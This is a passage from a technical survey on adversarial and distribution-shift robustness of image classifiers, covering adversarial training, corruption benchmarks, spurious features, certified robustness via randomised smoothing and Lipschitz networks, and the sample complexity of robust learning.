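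Training on the errors did not help either. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of them to a training set of 100,000 examples, and the search still succeeded every time. They explain that the errors came from the same distribution as the training data, so adding them was much like making the training set slightly larger. The remaining errors lay close to the true border between the two classes, where random training examples rarely fall.

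### Submitting ordinary photographs

An attacker can skip this kind of search and submit photographs that other people have taken. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that attackers can imitate a model's known natural errors instead of calculating perturbations. In 2019, an attacker could have fooled DenseNet-121 about 98% of the time by downloading ImageNet-A and picking a photograph at random.

The same attack would rarely work on PEcore G if the attacker picked photographs at random. But a score of 92.6% means that the model gets about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A wrong. An attacker who can test the model beforehand can find those 555, submit only those, and succeed every time. The score is a fair guide to how the model would do on a photographer's pictures that happen to be as unusual as those in ImageNet-A, but not on pictures chosen because the model gets them wrong.

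A natural picture can therefore be part of an attack, and a picture can look unnatural without any attacker being involved, like an ImageNet-C photograph with computer-generated frost. If a developer tried to protect a classifier by rejecting every picture that looked artificial, the filter might stop some adversarial perturbations, but it would also reject frosted photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. It would still accept the attacker's dragonfly pictures, because they are real photographs.

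## Does robustness to one bring robustness to the other?

A developer who can't filter out damaging inputs can try to train the classifier to handle them. The best-known method for attacks is adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbations chosen to raise its loss. If adversarial errors and errors under a distribution shift have a common cause, adversarial training might reduce both. In experiments, it has improved performance under some shifts, made no difference under others and worsened performance under a few.

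### Training around an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an attacker has changed every image:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum taken over every δ in Δ

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimisation around it is the training. In practice, the two alternate:

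1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD against the current network to find a damaging change for each image.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new changes because the network is now different.

Step 3 treats each δ as fixed, although new weights may make some other δ the worst one. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify treating δ as fixed. If the loss is smooth and δ maximizes it, the direction that lowers the loss at δ also lowers the maximum loss. PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but in their experiments the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

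### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unmodified images, by ten percentage points in Robey and colleagues' comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary models of the same design and finds a substantial loss, so differences in design don't explain it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as still hard to handle.

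Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose, for example, that one clearly visible feature matches the class in 95% of images of frogs and trucks, and no small change can alter it. Each image also has 10,000 faint features, which each average +0.04 for frogs and −0.04 for trucks, with a standard deviation of about 1. One faint feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it identifies the class with about three errors in 100,000 images. An attacker who can shift every faint feature by 0.08 can reverse that average and make a model that relies on it wrong almost every time. A model that uses only the visible feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but ignoring the faint features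 lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by almost five percentage points.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog has a boundary error of zero and an ordinary error of 90%. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give each type of error.

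When training data is scarce, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy by more than it improves resistance to attack. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, attacked CIFAR-10 images by covering a 2 × 2 patch with a black square. Adversarially trained networks made more errors under this attack than ordinary ones when the training set was small, and fewer when it was large.

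Clarysse and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers when one coordinate determines the class and the others contain only noise. If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, the noise alone can separate the classes by chance. An attack on the informative coordinate brings the classes closer together along it, so adversarial training gives that coordinate less weight and the noise more. This happens with attacks that remove information about the class, such as a black square, but not necessarily with faint perturbations.

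### Worst-case changes and random noise in training

A developer could also train on random noise, which doesn't require running an attack. When images have thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension almost always has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Training on this noise therefore lowers the average loss at about that distance from each image, while adversarial training lowers the highest loss at any distance up to the perturbation budget.

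In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image. Its loss was lowest on images with nearly that much noise and higher on cleaner ones. Adding noise to only half of the training images largely solved this problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, from 80.5% to 85.0%.

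Whether adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images depended on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network scored 74.5% and a network trained against perturbations of up to 1/255 scored 82.7%. A network trained with the usual budget of 8/255 was the most resistant to attack but scored only 73.8%. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger budget lowers ordinary accuracy more, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

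This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C, while *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that it could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used ready-made robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget. But even with the best budget, their accuracy on corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, their best adversarially trained network scored 83.4%, slightly less than the network trained with noise on half of its images, which had an advantage because several of the test corruptions are noise.

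### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

An average over 15 corruptions hides large differences between them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The fourth network in the table was trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes those.

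| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

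Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on shot noise and lowered it by 17 on fog. Whether it made the network more robust overall depends on the measure used. Average accuracy rose, but so did the mean corruption error, from 100 for the ordinary network to 108. Mean corruption error compares error rates as ratios, so a given rise in error counts for more on corruptions where the ordinary network has a low error rate. On brightened pictures, for example, the error rate more than doubled, from 5.1% to 13.0%.

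Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up fine detail. Noise has much more of its strength in high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, and blur mostly removes or alters high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

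To test the explanation, the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to the images, always at the same strength. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Networks trained either way seem to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. Filtering fine detail out of the images before they reached an ordinary network had a similar effect, improving accuracy on noise and blur but reducing it on fog and contrast changes.

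Frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random low-frequency noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain relatively little information there, but that it can't learn to ignore low ones. Fog also has a structure that random noise lacks, even when the two match in frequency.

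AutoAugment did best on average, although its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on unmodified images. Training on varied changes makes a network less likely to specialise, whereas training on either noise or small perturbations pushes it towards ignoring fine detail.

### From altered pictures to new photographs

The fog in CIFAR-10-C is added to existing pictures by computer. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tests whether robustness to such changes carries over to new photographs. It evaluates 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including corruptions, PGD attacks and seven natural shifts.

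More accurate models usually do better everywhere, so a high score on new photographs doesn't prove that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve β to the models that had no special training for robustness. It predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard test. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

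ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new photographs, while another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those standard scores usually get 70% and 81% on the new photographs, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 percentage points and the second −5. The second model still labels more of the new photographs correctly. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when a developer adds a robustness method to a given model.

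On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test set with newly collected photographs, the curve predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly from its standard accuracy. The table shows how strongly effective robustness on four sets of new images correlates with robustness to corruptions and attacks.

| New images | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
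|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that results on the altered pictures perfectly predicted results on the natural ones. The correlations between robustness to corruptions and robustness on video frames are high enough to suggest some connection, but a model's resistance to attacks is almost no help in predicting its performance on ImageNetV2.

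Adversarially trained models did show effective robustness in another test with the same videos. For each video, Taori and colleagues took a central frame and up to 20 similar neighbours, and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. This resembles an attack, although every frame is real. The adversarially trained models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but they started from lower accuracy. Among models based on ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained models' predictions changed less from frame to frame, but a user who needed correct labels would usually have been better off with the ordinary model.

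ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, every extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The filtering causes this sharp change, since models similar to ResNet-50 make the same mistakes, and those mistakes quickly become less common as models improve. Robustness methods made little difference to the scores.

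More training data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and the best network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Another network trained on 300 million images had −0.2, so a large amount of data isn't enough by itself. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They suggest that the variety or quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. Models trained on captioned pictures from the internet have since made much larger gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

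ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, toys and sculptures, was an exception to the weak results for adversarial training. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it, and its accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than that of its ordinary counterpart. This fits the frequency results, because a network that ignores fine detail should depend less on texture, which drawings and sculptures change. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a gain on recordings of birdsong.

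### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training may also make a model depend more on patterns that a natural shift is likely to break. A core feature, such as a bird's shape, determines the correct label, while a spurious feature, such as the water behind a duck, only tends to appear with that label in the training data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why a model under attack can benefit from using both.

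In a linear model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, an attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖, where θ is the list of weights and the norm depends on the kind of budget. Suppose a core and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. With a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an ℓ2 attack can shift the prediction by ε. With a weight of ½ on each feature, the predictions on training data are the same, but the attacker has to divide the budget between the features and can shift the prediction by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours using both features, and the model fails more often when their values differ.

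An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε, so spreading weight across features gives no protection. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker can change the model's output by at most ε/3 instead of ε. ℓ∞ adversarial training therefore increases reliance on spurious features only when they are large compared with the core ones.

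Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ImageNet networks adversarially trained with different norms and budgets. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% relative to matching ones for an ordinary ResNet-50, and by 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against large ℓ2 perturbations. In another test, they pasted land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. When the background did not match the bird, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did.

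Adversarial training reduced robustness only when the shift changed the background or setting. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and background alike, the ratio of corrupted to ordinary accuracy was about the same for all the networks. On ObjectNet, the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The same training method can thus improve accuracy on one of ImageNet-R and ObjectNet and reduce it on the other. A possible reason is that an attacker can change fine texture with a small perturbation but would need a much larger one to replace a lake in the background with a meadow. A model can therefore withstand small perturbations while still relying on the lake, but that reliance can cause errors when the lake is absent.

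### When the effect goes the other way

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions in which adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features:

- The core feature is a draw from a bell curve centred on yμ₁.
- The spurious feature is a draw from a bell curve centred on yμ₂ for a share ζ of the images, and on −yμ₂ for the rest.

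The separability of each feature is defined as m = μ²/σ², so a feature with a larger m is easier to use. A linear classifier is trained on clean data and used to compute perturbations, and a second classifier is trained on the perturbed data. Both are then compared on test data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

With σ = 1 and weights w₁ and w₂, the accuracy on images whose features agree is

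Φ( (w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²) )

and the plus sign becomes a minus for images whose features conflict. Test accuracy is the average of the two. Take ζ = 0.95, so that the spurious feature is right for 95% of training images, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The table shows the classifiers that are most accurate on the training data before and after the attack, for two choices of μ₁ and μ₂.

| Easier feature | Weights, clean training | Test accuracy | Weights, perturbed training | Test accuracy |
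|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2) | 1 and 0.89 | 63.0% | 1 and 1.73 | 54.8% |
| Core (μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1) | 1 and 0.35 | 96.4% | 1 and 0.31 | 96.7% |

The attack moves both features by 0.2 towards the wrong class. When μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 2, this removes 20% of the core feature's distance from zero but, on most images, only 10% of the spurious feature's. The second classifier therefore relies more on the spurious feature. When the core feature is easier, the percentages are reversed and the classifier relies more on the core feature.

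An ℓ2 attack is less likely to help because it puts most of its budget into the feature with the larger weight. In the second case, an ℓ2 attack of comparable size moves the core feature by 0.27 and the spurious one by 0.09, and test accuracy falls slightly, to 96.2%.

Wang and colleagues used a much smaller budget of 0.01 in their theoretical comparison and found the same pattern over a range of μ₁ and μ₂. They also found that ℓ∞ perturbations could help when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training, even if it was the easier one. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, gave similar results on artificial data. They did not test photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a lake or the shape of a duck is. Developers therefore can't yet use the analysis to predict which way adversarial training will change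 a real model.

### Robust accuracy under a shift

A model that resists attacks on ordinary test images may not resist them on foggy ones. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on new photographs and corrupted images as well as on the usual test sets. On average, the shifts lowered robust accuracy by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 for ImageNet models. For the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models, the drop was 30 points with fog and 32 with reduced contrast. The model with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under the shifts.

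Under most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary images. Li and colleagues extrapolated this trend and predicted that a hypothetical model that withstands every attack on ordinary images would have a robust accuracy of only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ attacks, and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For ImageNet in fog, a ten-point gain on ordinary images brings a gain of only about one point on foggy ones. The forecast assumes that new methods follow the same trend, and some already do better than predicted, mainly against types of attack that were not used in training.

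In the same benchmark, robustness to corruptions gives little protection against attacks. CARD-Deck and PLAT (Kireev et al.) are two of the leading methods for common corruptions. The table compares them with ordinary PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255.

| Method | Unmodified | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
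| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

PLAT is a form of adversarial training, but its designers tuned it for corruptions. A developer who chose a model by its score on bad-weather images would pick CARD-Deck, which an attacker would defeat on almost every image.

### Robust models and human judgement

Small perturbations hardly affect people, who can also recognise objects in fog, in drawings and on unusual backgrounds. If adversarial training made networks divide images into classes as people do, it should help with all of these. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does.

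The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make pictures on which two of them disagreed. For each picture, they chose a pair of classifiers and a pair of classes, such as lion and race car. An evolutionary search then adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier favoured "lion" and the other "race car", each as confidently as possible. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

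The four classifiers predicted an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched the individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not meaningless. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

Part of this result follows from the design. Two classifiers that disagree on every picture can't both match a person, so their average has to be 50%. But one could have matched people nearly every time while the other nearly always failed. Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier that judged pictures as people do, and it scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures that targeted it, far above any of the four classifiers.

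Testing each classifier on its own worst cases also understates how closely it usually matches people. On pictures made to target other classifiers, the same four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

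The study did not include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a model closer to human judgement than ordinary training does. Earlier work on small images suggests that it can, since people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed. Reznik and colleagues argue that adversarial training controls a network's behaviour only very close to its training photographs. Two networks can both be stable there and still separate lions from race cars at different points, neither of which matches where people would separate them.

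## What can be guaranteed against an attacker, and what against a shift?

Adversarial training can produce a network that withstands every attack its developers try, but a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one prediction, because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes that prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. If a model has 50% certified accuracy and 60% accuracy under attack, its robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

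A certificate requires a defined set of perturbations, and no such set is given for a natural shift such as fog or a new hospital. Guarantees under distribution shift therefore usually concern average error, and they depend on assumptions about the new data that are hard to check.

### Proving that a prediction cannot change

For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. The decision boundary is flat, so an image's distance from it is the absolute value of the image's score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weight vector. In the toy model with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, that length is about 55.4. A frog image with a score of 10 is 0.18 from the boundary, and no shorter change can change the model's answer to "truck".

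Neural networks have no such formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a damaging change exists within the budget. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, sometimes even when the prediction is safe. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that even the latest tools often cannot solve difficult cases.

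### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use a method called randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, called the base classifier, without analysing the network. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, applies f to each copy and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

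R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is 0.64, and g will answer "frog" for every image within that distance.

This formula assumes two classes. With more classes it is still valid, but it may understate the radius. If the runner-up class has probability p₂, the certified radius is ½σ[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]. If only 4% of the noisy copies in the example go to the runner-up, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.76.

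To see how random noise can give a worst-case guarantee, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. The two clouds overlap, so f can't give entirely different answers on them. All the defender knows about f is that it labels 90% of the original cloud "frog". The other 10% does the most harm if it consists of everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the attacker is moving the cloud straight towards that side. With this worst possible base classifier, the share of "frog" answers after the move is

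Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, the frog's share falls from 90% to 75% after a move of 0.3, to 61% after 0.5 and to 50% after 0.64, where it loses its majority. Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share. The proof therefore covers every δ shorter than R, and the random samples are used only to estimate p, not to search for a damaging perturbation.

Ford and colleagues' isoperimetric bound uses the same expression, but the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier f may misclassify a point right next to the original image. The smoothed classifier still classifies that point correctly because it returns f's most common answer over noisy copies of the point, and f classifies most of those copies correctly.

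### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many belong to that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in place of p to compute R. Otherwise, abstain.

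If 90% of 1,000 copies were frogs, using the lower limit would reduce the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.63. More copies also raise the largest radius the method can certify. Even if f gives the same answer everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

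With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no image can therefore have a certified radius above 0.8. A larger σ raises that limit but hides more of each image, so the model misclassifies more of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states that a single noise level cannot perform well at both small and large radii, and uses several. Its base classifiers clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise, before an ordinary classifier labels it.

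In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the model abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues point out that although a perturbation shorter than R can't give the wrong class a majority, an attacker can use one to bring the vote so close to a tie that the model often abstains.

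### Networks built or trained for certification

The guarantee from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on sampling. Other methods give certificates without that uncertainty. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose score can't change quickly as the input moves. If moving the input by any distance t changes the score by at most K × t, then K is called a Lipschitz constant. In a two-class model that switches its answer at zero, an input with a score of size s keeps its answer under any change shorter than s/K.

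Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but this K may be far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if each layer shrinks the directions that the previous one stretched. LipNeXt avoids most of this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which leave all distances unchanged. Its other operations never increase a distance, so K is 1 for the whole network.

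Bound propagation works with more conventional networks and follows a range of possible values from the input to the output. Suppose two input values are both 0.5 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit in the first layer subtracts the second value from the first, so its output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Another unit adds the two values, so its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next layer adds the outputs of these units, the simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4.

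The true range is only 0.8 to 1.2, because the second input value cancels out and the result is always twice the first. Interval bound propagation gives a wider range because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently. If the model outputs "frog" whenever the result is above 0.7, the prediction is safe, but the method can't certify it.

These unnecessary margins grow from layer to layer, so developers usually train networks to be easier to certify. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation that PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound instead. The best current methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues do this by training a certifiable network to learn from the outputs of an adversarially trained one. Somewhat surprisingly, training with loose interval bounds works better than with more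 precise ones. One explanation is that precise bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy, by an amount developers can adjust. Kaulen and colleagues object that most papers report only one setting of this trade-off per method. When they tuned each method across the whole trade-off, they found that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially for larger perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods based on Lipschitz constants as the undisputed leaders.

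### How much current certificates cover

The table shows results for the largest LipNeXt models. The CIFAR-10 model has 512 million weights and was trained with additional computer-generated images. The two ImageNet models have 2 billion weights each and were designed for different budgets.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
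| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at a budget of 1, LipNeXt improves on earlier Lipschitz networks by 8 percentage points. But in 2019 Cohen and colleagues had already used smoothing to certify 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at that budget. A developer who can accept a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate can therefore get much better coverage on large photographs with smoothing.

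Even small, harmless changes can exceed these budgets. Raising every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5 out of 255 makes it slightly brighter but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.09, more than twice the largest CIFAR-10 budget in the table. The model may well classify the brighter image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. Tramèr and colleagues exploited this by changing what an image showed without changing the certified prediction. Even certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions, can mislead. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog has a certified accuracy of 10% at every budget. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

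Each certificate is still valid under a distribution shift, such as from clear photographs to foggy ones, because its proof makes no assumption about where the photograph came from. But certified accuracy is an average over a test set. If fog makes the network less confident in its predictions, fewer photographs will have a certificate, and the developer can't learn how many fewer from a test on clear photographs.

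To certify a prediction against fog, a researcher first has to describe mathematically what fog can do to a picture. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes work on models of natural variation and on certificates for real-world distribution shifts. Such a certificate covers only the effects included in the mathematical description, and real fog may have others.

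### How many examples does robust learning need?

A certificate applies to a model that is already trained, while learning theory is about how many training examples a learner needs before it makes few errors on new ones. That number depends on how flexible the available classifiers are. One measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

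Suppose each input is a single number, and each classifier labels everything below some cutoff a frog and everything above it a truck. This class of classifiers can give one input either label, but it can't label the smaller of two inputs a truck and the larger a frog, so its VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers on inputs with d coordinates, the VC dimension is d + 1.

Theorists model an attacker with a perturbation map U, which assigns a perturbation set U(x) to each input x. The sets can take any form, as long as the learner knows them. A classifier's robust error is one minus its robust accuracy.

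Without an attacker, if some classifier in the class makes no errors, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to v/η to reach an error rate of η, where v is the VC dimension of the class. If even the best classifier makes errors, the learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to v/η² to come within η of that classifier's error rate. These rates are distribution-free, meaning that this many examples is enough for any distribution. For the hardest distributions, no learner can do substantially better.

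### An example in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and coauthors showed in 2018 that an attacker can make learning much harder for some distributions. In a simplified version of their example, each image shows a frog or a truck and has 10,000 values. Across frog images, each value averages either +1 or −1, and the learner doesn't know which. Across truck images, each average has the opposite sign. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides most of this pattern in any single value.

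A linear classifier trained on a single frog image can use that image's 10,000 values as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 values, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 new images wrong. An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5 can move the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes. The noise makes that sum about four times as large as it would be with the correct weights, so the attack succeeds almost every time.

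If the learner reverses the signs of the values in any truck images and then averages ten examples, the weights contain less noise and the error under the same attack falls below 1%. With the correct weights, the error would be almost zero. In the full result, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy however many values an image has, as long as the noise grows no faster than a certain rate. But the number of examples that any learner needs for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values.

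### From an exponential bound to the ordinary rate

In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked how much more data learning can require in general when there is an attacker. They studied robust empirical risk minimisation, an idealised form of adversarial training that picks the classifier in a class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. They found a class with a VC dimension of only 1 and a perturbation map for which this method fails, as does every other method that has to pick a single classifier from the class.

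A majority vote among several classifiers can withstand an attacker who could fool any one of them alone. Suppose three classifiers label every unperturbed frog correctly, but each mislabels one input in every frog's perturbation set, and the three inputs are different. An attacker facing one of the classifiers submits the input it mislabels and succeeds every time. If the three vote, any input the attacker submits can fool at most one of them, and the other two outvote it.

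Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used votes of this kind to prove that robust learning is possible for any class with a finite VC dimension, v. Their bound on the number of examples was proportional to v × v*, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, v*, is the VC dimension with the roles of classifiers and inputs exchanged, and it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for v = 10.

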